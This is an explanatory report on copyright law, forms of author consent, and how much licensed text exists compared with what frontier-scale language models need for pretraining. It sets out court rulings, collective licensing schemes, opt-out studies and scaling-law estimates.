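# Could consent-based licensing supply enough data to train frontier-scale models?

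## How language models use text, and why permission is disputed

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly choosing a plausible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing, most of it taken from the public web without asking the people who wrote it. Authors, publishers and music companies have sued over this in the United States and in Europe. One proposed remedy is consent-based licensing, under which developers would train only on text whose owners had agreed, usually for a fee. Organisations that represent many owners would do much of the negotiating. Whether such a system could gather enough text for the strongest models depends as much on how much text is available as on the law.

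### Pretraining and its raw material

Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of repeatedly predicting the next token in a text. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training software computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if the text reads "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The software then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make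 "Paris" more likely. If the probability rises to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. Pretraining reduces the average penalty over the corpus, the entire body of training text.

Pretraining needs no human labeling because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position, so developers can use almost any writing. They want a lot of it because a model must learn some of the grammar, facts and reasoning behind physics textbooks, Python programs and forum arguments to predict all of them well. Later stages of training, which teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems, matter a great deal to the finished product but use far less outside writing. The dispute over permission is therefore mostly about pretraining.

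Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, according to *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* by the copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025). That is as much text as about 113 million novels of 133,000 tokens each.

Most training text comes from web crawls. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes regular snapshots of billions of pages that anyone can download. Developers filter out spam and duplicates, then add denser material such as books, computer code from public repositories, scientific papers, encyclopaedias and discussion forums. The books are the most disputed source. Several large developers reportedly trained on Books3, a pirated collection of around 190,000 titles.

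### Why training raises a copyright question

Copyright protects a piece of writing as soon as its author sets it down, without registration or a printed notice, and in most countries it lasts for decades after the author's death. So nearly everything on the modern web, including product reviews and forum posts, belongs to someone, and often the owner is not the website that hosts it. Reddit's users, for example, keep the copyright in their posts and give the company only a broad licence, which is why, as Sag points out, Reddit could never sue an AI developer for infringing that copyright.

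Copyright lets a work's rightsholder decide who may reproduce it. Training reproduces works several times. A crawler downloads a copy, engineers clean and store further copies, and the training computers load the text again. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (a legal adviser to the EU's highest court), accepts in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that training involves reproduction. Developers reply that copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, and that the copies are only a step towards statistical patterns that nobody owns. The lawsuits are largely about whether this argument excuses the copying.

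### The law in the United States

American developers rely on fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market.

Two federal judges in California applied this test to language models in the same week of June 2025, and both ruled for the developers on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) focuses on this distinction. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta largely because the plaintiffs, who were authors, had produced too little evidence of harm to their market, and he added that training without permission would often be illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training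 Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each judge decided on the facts before the court and left later cases open.

In September 2026, by contrast, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defense. The start-up ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. ROSS's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions graded from "great" to "irrelevant". It drew many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write for each case. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this use of the headnotes was not fair and upheld judgment for Thomson Reuters over 2,243 of them. It was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI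 training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

It is unclear how much the ruling means for ChatGPT or Claude. The court called the matter "an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's tool was not generative, since it returned passages from existing judicial opinions and wrote nothing new. ROSS had also set out to replace the product it copied from, which is harder to defend than training a model on a newspaper among millions of other sources.

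Nothing since has settled the question. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. In an April 2026 filing, the company said that it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted items and that this was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The judge appeared open to that defence at a hearing in October 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*. The combined suits against OpenAI are also pending. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that sides with the developers, describes them as the most important chance yet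 to resolve the issue. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still counted the law as unsettled on 5 November.

Whether licensing is feasible affects the legal dispute. If a working market in training licences exists, unlicensed copying deprives rightsholders of income from it, and the fourth factor leans against fair use. If no such market could exist, the developers' case is stronger. In *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (2025), Matthew Stratton, a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, argues that developers therefore have a motive to call licensing impossible, and even to label their licences as payments for access. Publishers have the opposite motive, so estimates from both sides deserve some suspicion.

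### The law in the European Union

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining (automated analysis), including for commercial purposes, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. This is an opt-out system, so a rightsholder who does nothing has in effect allowed the copying. The system works poorly in practice. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, no standard format exists for a machine-readable opt-out, many crawlers seem to ignore rightsholders' signals, and courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what counts as a valid reservation.

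Legislators wrote the exception before ChatGPT existed, and critics doubt that it covers generative models. Advocate General Szpunar thinks it generally does. He gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v. Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, in which a Hungarian web publisher is suing over Google's Gemini chatbot. He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He addressed them anyway for completeness, but warned that some of these views were provisional. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) states that an advocate general's opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

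The exception may excuse the copying done for training but not what remains in the model afterwards. Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce snippets of it word for word. In November 2025 a Munich court found that such memorisation can infringe copyright, in a suit over song lyrics that the German music society GEMA had brought against OpenAI. Wolters Kluwer notes that developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates and filtering outputs, but cannot eliminate it. A developer who relies on the exception therefore still carries some legal risk, which is one reason to want a licence even where the law does not clearly require one.

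So neither legal system currently imposes a general duty to ask permission before training. Consent-based licensing would come about through a change in the rules, or because developers adopted it to avoid legal uncertainty.

### Collecting societies

GEMA is a collecting society, a type of organisation that appears in most proposals for such a change. Collecting societies license many rightsholders' works together and share out the fees. A café that plays records all day could never negotiate with every songwriter, so in the United States it can buy a blanket licence from the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP). For one fee, the café may play anything in ASCAP's repertoire, meaning the works the society is entitled to license. ASCAP gathers data on what gets played and divides the money accordingly. Sag reports that ASCAP writes no cheque for less than $100 and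 makes no direct deposit of less than $1, so the songwriters with the fewest plays receive nothing.

Collective licensing would let an AI developer sign one contract, or a few dozen, in place of millions. The Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and the Copyright Licensing Agency in Britain, which both developed to license photocopying, have announced licences for AI use. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for collective licensing agreements sector by sector. What rightsholders have agreed to depends on the scheme, since some schemes cover only people who joined and others cover everyone in a category.

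### The sceptical argument

Many copyright scholars and most AI developers think that this cannot work for the strongest models, usually called frontier models. Their reasons differ, but set out as a single argument they come to this:

1. A frontier model needs tens of trillions of tokens of pretraining text.
2. Public domain text, which copyright does not protect, and openly licensed text, whose owners let anyone use it for any purpose, fall far short of that amount.
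3. Voluntary collective licences cannot fill the gap, because too few rightsholders join.
4. Schemes that also cover rightsholders who never joined could reach much more text, but they weaken the consent that was the point of licensing.
5. Even with every rightsholder willing, the price of that much text would be prohibitive.
6. A developer cannot make up for a small corpus by repeating it or by adding text that a model has written.

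Therefore a rule that allows training only with permission means weaker models.

The first premise sets the demand for text, and the next four each rule out a source of supply. The sixth rules out reducing the need for new text. If the sixth is false, the first loses much of its force, because a developer could reach the same total with far fewer tokens of fresh writing. Unlike the others, the fourth depends on a judgement about what consent requires, so no count of tokens could refute it. The conclusion is also a matter of degree, since a government might accept a model six months behind the frontier and refuse one five years behind, though both are weaker.

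Sag makes the argument most clearly, though he says little about the total price and relies instead on the cost of dealing with millions of small owners whose individual works are worth almost nothing to a developer. He grants that the impossibility of licensing at scale does not by itself show that unlicensed training is fair. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, is also sceptical of collective licences for training. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, when it told the US Copyright Office that the range of material on the internet made licensing every work "effectively impossible".

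Lawyers for publishers and collecting societies reject the conclusion. Stratton, who makes the fullest case among them, calls the challenge of licensing the whole internet a "red herring" and claims only that professional writing can be licensed. The number of licences needed for that looks manageable. The Association of American Publishers has about 110 members, and a licence from a single publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles, over half as many as Books3 contained. Fifteen news groups account for roughly a tenth of the web addresses in OpenWebText, a public imitation of an early OpenAI training set. Stratton leaves open how anyone would license writing by non-professionals.

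The two sides are therefore arguing about different bodies of text. Even if developers can license text from publishers and newspapers, Sag could still hold that a frontier model needs far more than they have. Stratton could hold that developers should pay for books while accepting that nobody will ever license every forum post. Their factual disagreement is over whether professional writing, together with text that is already free to use, is enough to train a frontier model.

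## What counts as consent to training

How much text a developer could gather with permission depends on what counts as permission. A novelist who signs a contract stating the fee and the use has clearly consented. A blogger's failure to block a crawler is not consent, although the EU exception treats it almost the same as a signed contract. Most licensing proposals fall between these two cases.

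Medical ethics has the most developed account of valid consent. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) summarises its conditions: a person must be capable of deciding, know what they are agreeing to, and choose freely. European data protection law adds that consent must be specific to a purpose and that people can withdraw it at any time. India's data protection law is similar. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it requires withdrawing to be as easy as agreeing, and a new purpose such as model training generally needs fresh consent.

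Those rules protect personal data, and copyright works differently. Authors routinely sign away rights for decades, and a film deal is considered valid even if the author cannot cancel it at will. The data protection standard is therefore useful for comparison but too strict to require for copyright permission.

### Six forms of permission

The table runs from the strongest form to the weakest.

| Form | Who decides | What they know | Can the author refuse? | Can the author withdraw? |
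|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, paid opt-in | The author | The use, the fee and the main terms | Yes | When the term ends, for new training only |
| Publisher's or platform's licence | The company, under its contract with the author | The company knows the deal; the author may not | Only if the contract allows it | Rarely |
| Open licence | The author | The licence terms, but not the future uses | Yes, by not applying one | No |
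| Extended collective licence | A collecting society | The society knows the deal; authors who never joined may not | Yes, by opting out | By opting out later, for new training only |
| Exception with opt-out | The legislature | The author may not know that anyone is copying | Yes, by reserving the right | By reserving it later, for new copying only |
| Statutory licence | The legislature | The author may not know that anyone is copying | No | No |

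HarperCollins offered some of its authors a specific, paid opt-in in November 2024. According to Publishers Weekly (2024), an AI company would pay $5,000 a book, split evenly between author and publisher, to train on selected older nonfiction titles for three years. The company agreed to limit verbatim reproduction and not to train on pirated books. HarperCollins did not publicly name the company, a detail an author might care about.

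Nobody has tried opt-in consent across the existing web. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, point out that today's opt-in collections mostly gather new material, such as chatbot conversations that users agree to share. Opt-in for web text would mean asking people to release old writing they never meant for training.

When a publisher or platform licenses text, the person who wrote it may never hear of the deal. But the company that signs knows what it is selling and can bargain over it, which is the main reason to rank this form of consent above an open licence. That ranking is debatable, because a blogger who deliberately chose an open licence made more of a choice than a forum user who clicked through the terms of service.

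An extended collective licence covers authors who never joined the collecting society, so their silence counts as consent. This is still a stronger form of consent than a copyright exception alone, because an organisation accountable to at least some authors has negotiated the terms and a fee.

Silence also counts as consent under the EU's text and data mining exception. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. The list of sites came from Common Crawl, so it missed many that block Common Crawl's crawler, but even in a random sample of Slovak domains only 4.3% opted out.

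Platform and hosting defaults, rather than site owners' decisions, produced 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. When a vendor turned the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves. One e-commerce platform's template accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, and without it the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84%. So an opt-out may not be the owner's refusal, and the absence of one is even weaker evidence of agreement. Lawenda notes that it is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightsholder's decision.

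A statutory licence ranks last because the author cannot refuse it. It does pay, and a writer who mainly wants money may reasonably prefer it to an unpaid exception with an opt-out that crawlers ignore. The ranking considers only consent, not fairness to authors. It omits American fair use because a developer relying on it needs no permission and pays nobody.

### Hard cases

Suppose a teacher put her lesson notes online in 2010 under CC BY, a standard Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt a work for any purpose if they credit the author. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal analysis, concludes that she consented to training, because the right to reproduce and adapt covers every step of the process unless another licence term restricts it. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) calls this kind of reasoning a fallacy because a Creative Commons licence settles only copyright.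 It cites collections of face images, since deleted, whose makers had treated such licences as consent. But the missing consent there was largely that of the people in the pictures, which a photographer's licence could not have supplied. Text about private individuals raises the same problem, but the teacher's permission for her own words still stands.

Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) says that the organisation did not design its licences with today's commercial AI in mind, and that its licensors disagree about AI, some of them irreconcilably. But it also acknowledges that people read the licences as permission to train because the licences grant broad permissions with few conditions.

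On balance, the teacher's permission should count. She agreed to uses she could not foresee, and allowing such uses is much of the point of an open licence. The strongest objection is that she cannot withdraw her permission. Creative Commons warns licensors that anyone who receives the work may rely on the licence for as long as copyright lasts, even if the licensor takes down their own copy or also offers the work on other terms.

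Her permission also requires credit. For training, Creative Commons suggests that a link to the dataset's source could be enough, and notes that licence conditions bind a developer only where copyright law requires permission. Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation are not open in the sense used here, and a cautious commercial developer would leave out text released under them.

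Consent is harder to judge for forum posts. Reddit does not own its users' posts, but its terms let it sublicense them, including for AI training. It made such deals with Google and, in May 2024, with OpenAI. Sag thinks the deals had more to do with access to the posts than with copyright. If a platform sells only access, nobody with power over the copyright has consented. If it passes on a right that users granted in its terms, the developer does have the writers' permission, but that consent is weak, because few people read the terms and the only way to refuse is to post elsewhere.

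A forum's refusal represents its users no better than its consent does. Sites usually refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of datasets of web images and captions, found that the site maintainers who control this file often do not own the content. It recommends an opt-in system instead.

Whether a publisher can license a novel for training without asking the novelist depends on her contract. If she transferred the relevant rights, the publisher is the rightsholder and its signature is legally enough. Older contracts rarely mention AI, so it may be unclear who holds the right. HarperCollins avoided the problem by asking each author and adding a clause to the contracts of those who agreed. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, found that they all opposed training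 on copyrighted creative work unless the creator consents and is paid. It cautiously supports deals like HarperCollins's as long as they remain voluntary.

Academic publishers, including Taylor & Francis and Wiley, have also signed AI deals, according to The Bookseller. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) argues that academic publishing contracts should forbid publishers from training on articles without the author's consent.

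The answer affects how much text is available. Stratton's point that one publisher's licence could cover more than 100,000 titles holds only where contracts let the publisher license the books without asking their authors. Otherwise, licensing them would mean writing to tens of thousands of authors, many of whom will not reply.

Some copyright owners would be impossible to find. If a novelist died in 1970, copyright in her books lasts until the end of 2040 in the EU, and by now it may belong to a grandchild who has never heard of them. Sag notes that nobody actively manages the vast majority of works. An opt-in scheme cannot reach this heir, and the heir's silence is not consent. Yet leaving the books out protects nobody in particular, since the heir neither objects nor earns anything. This is the strongest argument for extended licences, under which a collecting society can license the books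 and hold the fee in case the owner comes forward.

### Withdrawal after training

If an author withdraws consent after training, removing the influence of their text from the model is technically difficult. Machine unlearning, in its strict sense, means changing the trained model until it is practically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same corpus without that text. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues for this definition because developers can also block a model from reproducing a text, which may leave the text's influence in place. For example, a model that learned to solve equations partly from a withdrawn textbook can still solve them after developers block it from quoting the book.

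Retraining is the certain way to meet the definition. For a single novel in a corpus the size of Llama 3's, that means repeating the whole training run to remove about one part in 113 million of the data. Methods that use less compute only approximate the result of retraining, and it is hard to tell how well they work. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard tests overstate forgetting, because a model can pass a test on the withdrawn book itself and still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction.

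Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that nobody can meaningfully withdraw consent once a model has been trained. That is true of that model, but an author can still keep their text out of the next one. Developers train new models often, so a developer who honoured withdrawals at each new run would gradually stop using the text. The HarperCollins deal's three-year limit can work this way, though the expiry of a licence does not remove a book's influence from existing models. If a developer uses the old model to generate training text for its successor, some of the withdrawn book's influence may also carry over, and by then nobody can trace it to the author.

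No form of permission in the table lets authors withdraw their work completely, so a more reasonable standard for consent is that they have a real chance to say no before training.

### The case for finer-grained opt-in

In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue that even a real yes or no to training is too crude. They work at Sony AI, part of a group with a large music business. In their view, a rightsholder who agrees to training accepts every later use of the model indefinitely, while one who refuses gives up any benefit. They would keep opt-in for training and add a check each time someone uses the model. Rightsholders would record their conditions in a registry and could change them, revoke them or set an end date. Software would compare each request with the registry, and unlisted works would be off limits.

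In one example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Grimes allows people to combine her voice with their own original material but not with somebody else's song, so the software refuses and suggests a request she would permit.

The scheme is attractive because revocation would take effect at the next request, with no retraining. But it suits music better than pretraining language models. Users can name a singer or a novelist in a request, but someone asking for help with a letter to the tax office names nobody, and the answer draws on patterns from an enormous number of texts. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can give consent on behalf of a whole genre or era. For text, then, the registry could restrict imitation of particular writers but would do little about the general skill a model gains from their work.

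It would also add to the conditions that someone has to track for every work. Hutiri and colleagues list several unsolved problems: co-owners may set conflicting conditions, it is unclear who should run the registry or how it would work across legal systems, and nobody has shown that software can check requests accurately. Consent is also harder to get when several people hold rights in one work. Suppose a translated novel needs consent from the author, the translator and the publisher, and each agrees 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three agree only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If each also attaches conditions, the usable share falls further, because a single training run has to satisfy all of them.

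Collective licensing is cheap largely because all the authors it covers accept the same terms. A licence that follows each author's wishes more closely costs more to administer and is likely to supply less text.

### What people say they want

Opinion surveys give some idea of how much consent people expect. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared the views of 212 members of the public with those of 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry. Only 4% of the public favoured letting companies train without consent, while 90% opposed it. Among practitioners, 31% were in favour and 64% were opposed.

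The gap between the groups is more informative than the exact figures. The researchers collected responses in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a site where people swap surveys. Most respondents were European, over half were millennials, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. Loakman and Lin describe the result as a view about copyrighted material, but the question asked whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". It did not mention copyright, and some people may have been thinking of their privacy. It also did not mention any drawback of requiring consent, such as weaker models.

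Taken literally, "explicit informed consent" would rule out the EU exception, extended licences and perhaps Reddit's terms of service. Respondents probably did not mean anything so precise. The survey is decent evidence that people dislike training without consent, but it does little to establish which form of consent would satisfy them.

### A working definition

Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies, already applies a workable standard. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be licensed by contract from a party with the right to license it, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain, or owned by the developer. Fairly Trained does not certify models that rely on fair use. It acknowledges in *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* that creators disagree about whether a content company's agreement is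 enough.

This report counts opt-in licences as consent, whether they come from the author, from a publisher or platform with the right to grant them, or from a collecting society acting for people who joined its scheme. Open licences also count, including those that authors chose before language models existed. Public domain text needs no consent. Statutory licences and exceptions do not count, even those with an opt-out. Extended collective licences are a disputed middle case because authors can refuse, but only if they know about the licence.

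## How much text a frontier model needs and how much rightsholders hold

Sceptics of licensing start from the claim that a frontier model needs tens of trillions of tokens. Some developers publish the size of their pretraining runs, and several runs since 2024 have used more than 30 trillion tokens. The companies with the strongest models mostly don't publish this figure, so it has to be calculated.

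### Disclosed training sizes

In April 2024, Meta reported that Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A year later, Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3. *Kimi K2* (2025), published by the Chinese company Moonshot that July, reports 15.5 trillion for a model with a trillion parameters.

The American start-up Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and NVIDIA assembled a 25-trillion-token corpus for the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). For NVIDIA's next model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts the first 15 trillion tokens at about 75% of pretraining, which implies a total of roughly 20 trillion. DeepSeek trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens. Several smaller runs came later in 2026, with 8.2 trillion tokens in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), 12.5 trillion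 in *Motif 3* (2026) and 7.1 trillion in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

These totals are only roughly comparable, because each developer counts with its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Motif's tokenizer fits more text into each token than most, and its developers estimate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any other tokenizer they tested.

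The corpora also overlap heavily. NVIDIA has publicly released much of its pretraining text, and that text makes up about 70% of Motif 3's corpus. A.X K2 and Instella-MoE also use NVIDIA's filtered web pages. Instella-MoE's developers say all their pretraining data comes from open datasets, meaning datasets that anyone can download. The web pages in them come from Common Crawl, and nobody asked the writers for permission.

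OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish token counts for their leading models. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) leaves GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of its list of dataset sizes for this reason. Alibaba has become less open as its models have improved. It gave only "trillions" of tokens for Qwen3.5, and disclosed neither the training data nor the number of parameters for Qwen3.7-Max (*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*). Laboratories generally also keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

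### Deriving the need from computation

A developer with a fixed budget of computation has to choose between a bigger model and more text. The usual guide is a formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give it as:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

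*L* is the average penalty the model incurs on text it has not seen, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the penalty that no model can remove, because language is never fully predictable. The second term is the added penalty from having too few parameters, and the third is the added penalty from having too little training text. These two terms shrink more and more slowly as *N* and *D* grow.

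Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations. Processing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes four more. For a fixed number of operations, doubling the text means halving the model. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) estimated that the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter.

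The amount of text follows from the budget. If *N* = *D*/20, the number of operations is 6 × *D*²/20, or 0.3*D*², and so *D* is the square root of the operations divided by 0.3. For a run of 10^26 operations:

D = √(10^26 / 0.3) ≈ 1.8 × 10^13

That is about 18 trillion tokens, for a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues use the same formula to guess that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which each took around 5 × 10^25 operations to train, were each trained on about 13 trillion tokens.

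Because the text needed grows with the square root of computation, four times the computation calls for only twice the text. A developer with half the text can therefore make good use of only a quarter of the computation, unless they repeat text or depart from the 20-to-1 ratio.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. These included some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). So 10^26 operations is a realistic size for a frontier run, and on the high side for many. Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, thinks they probably did, and guesses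 that the biggest run of 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27. A run of that size would need about 71 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter.

### What the calculation leaves out

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the strongest model for a given training budget, but developers also pay to run the model. A small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one of the same ability, so many developers go far beyond 20. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), with about a billion parameters, was trained on 5 trillion tokens, or nearly 5,000 per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues consider five times the standard ratio reasonable for future frontier models. At 10^26 operations, that raises the text needed by a factor of √5, to about 41 trillion tokens.

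Mixture-of-experts models complicate the calculation further because each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so the number of operations depends on the active parameters, not the total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion operations, or 10^25. That is a tenth of the computation in the worked example, with nearly twice the text. Counting all its parameters gives about 21 tokens per parameter, close to the old ratio. Researchers have not settled on a best ratio for these models. Nesov guesses 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, which would mean that a model trained with 10^26 operations needs 32 to 45 trillion tokens.

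A model needs less text for a given amount of computation if some of that computation goes to reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems and learns from scores on its attempts, which uses a lot of computation but little outside writing. Anthropic's 10^26 figure includes this stage, according to company co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose clarification was reported by backslashN. If reinforcement learning took half the computation, pretraining would need only 13 trillion tokens.

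It also improves models without more pretraining text. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss (the average penalty on new text) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. The tests used different settings, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, a developer short of text can use its computation for something other than pretraining.

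Disclosed token totals include machine-generated text. Arcee's 20-trillion-token mix includes more than 8 trillion generated tokens, so people wrote at most 12 trillion. In Nemotron 3 Ultra's corpus, web pages and text generated from them made up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second, or about 9 trillion tokens together. Rewriting a web page with a model produces more tokens, but the page still had an author, so the question of permission remains.

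With all these adjustments, a frontier model plausibly needs between about 13 trillion and 45 trillion tokens. The basic formula gives 18 trillion, which is towards the low end. That makes it a fair test for licensing, because a permitted corpus smaller than that would also fall short of the higher estimates.

### How much text exists

Villalobos and colleagues have made the most careful estimate of the text on the web. They estimate that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. Their published median is 510 trillion because they simulated a range of values for each input, and their 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They measured the average page length from Common Crawl but inferred the number of pages from search results, which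 is the source of most of the uncertainty. They estimate that Common Crawl alone contains 130 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues conclude that developers can train on only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss in model performance. They base this on experiments in which researchers discarded poor pages and measured the effect. That leaves 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens in Common Crawl and 51 to 204 trillion in the indexed web. A developer who wants 18 trillion from Common Crawl therefore needs at least a third of its usable text, and possibly more than it contains.

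Books are the largest body of professional writing. Google compared library catalogues in 2010 and counted about 130 million distinct books. In 2012, Google researchers published word counts from about 8 million scanned books, which averaged roughly 106,000 words each. That is close to the length of the 133,000-token novel used earlier. At 133,000 tokens each, 130 million books would contain about 17 trillion tokens. The count leaves out everything published since 2010, but it also counts the hardback and paperback of a novel as two books.

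The estimates for the other sectors are rougher. One estimate from 2010 put the number of scholarly articles at about 50 million, and adding 3 million a year since then gives roughly 100 million. The table's news figure assumes 10,000 newspapers, each publishing a fifth as much as the *New York Times* for 50 years. The code figure assumes 100 million distinct public projects, excluding copies and abandoned stubs. Any of these three estimates could easily be off by a factor of three.

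User posts contain far more text than all other sources. Villalobos and colleagues estimate from platforms' reported statistics that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. That is 75 to 200 words per day for each of about 5 billion users, which seems plausible if it includes messages.

| Sector | Multiplication | Tokens before any filtering | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed web | 250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 | 440 trillion (published median 510 trillion) | Page length measured, page count inferred |
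| Books | 130 million × 133,000 tokens | 17 trillion | Catalogue count from 2010, length measured on a sample |
| Journal articles | 100 million × 8,000 tokens | 0.8 trillion | Number extrapolated, length guessed |
| News | 10,000 papers × 10 million tokens a year × 50 years | 5 trillion | Guess |
| Public code | 100 million projects × 30,000 tokens | 3 trillion | Guess |
| User posts and messages | 5 billion users × 36,000 to 100,000 tokens a year | 180 to 500 trillion a year | Estimated from platform statistics |

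The rows overlap, because many articles, news stories and posts are also on the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that content platforms such as Facebook, and messaging apps such as WhatsApp, each hold around a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens. But they call training on this non-public text a grave violation of its writers' privacy. They also expect it to be of lower quality than web pages and too scattered among rival companies for any one developer to collect.

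Books, articles and news together come to about 23 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 18 trillion a frontier run needs. It is therefore plausible at first glance that professional writing could train a frontier model, but doing so would take almost every book, article and newspaper ever published, in every language.

### When human text runs out

Estimates of how much text developers need and how much exists can be combined to forecast when they will run out. Villalobos and colleagues first predicted a shortage of high-quality text by 2026. They revised this in 2024, partly because developers had learned to get more out of the same text by training on it several times (Fortune, 2024). The new forecast was that developers would run out of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or a year or two earlier if they trained well beyond 20 tokens per parameter.

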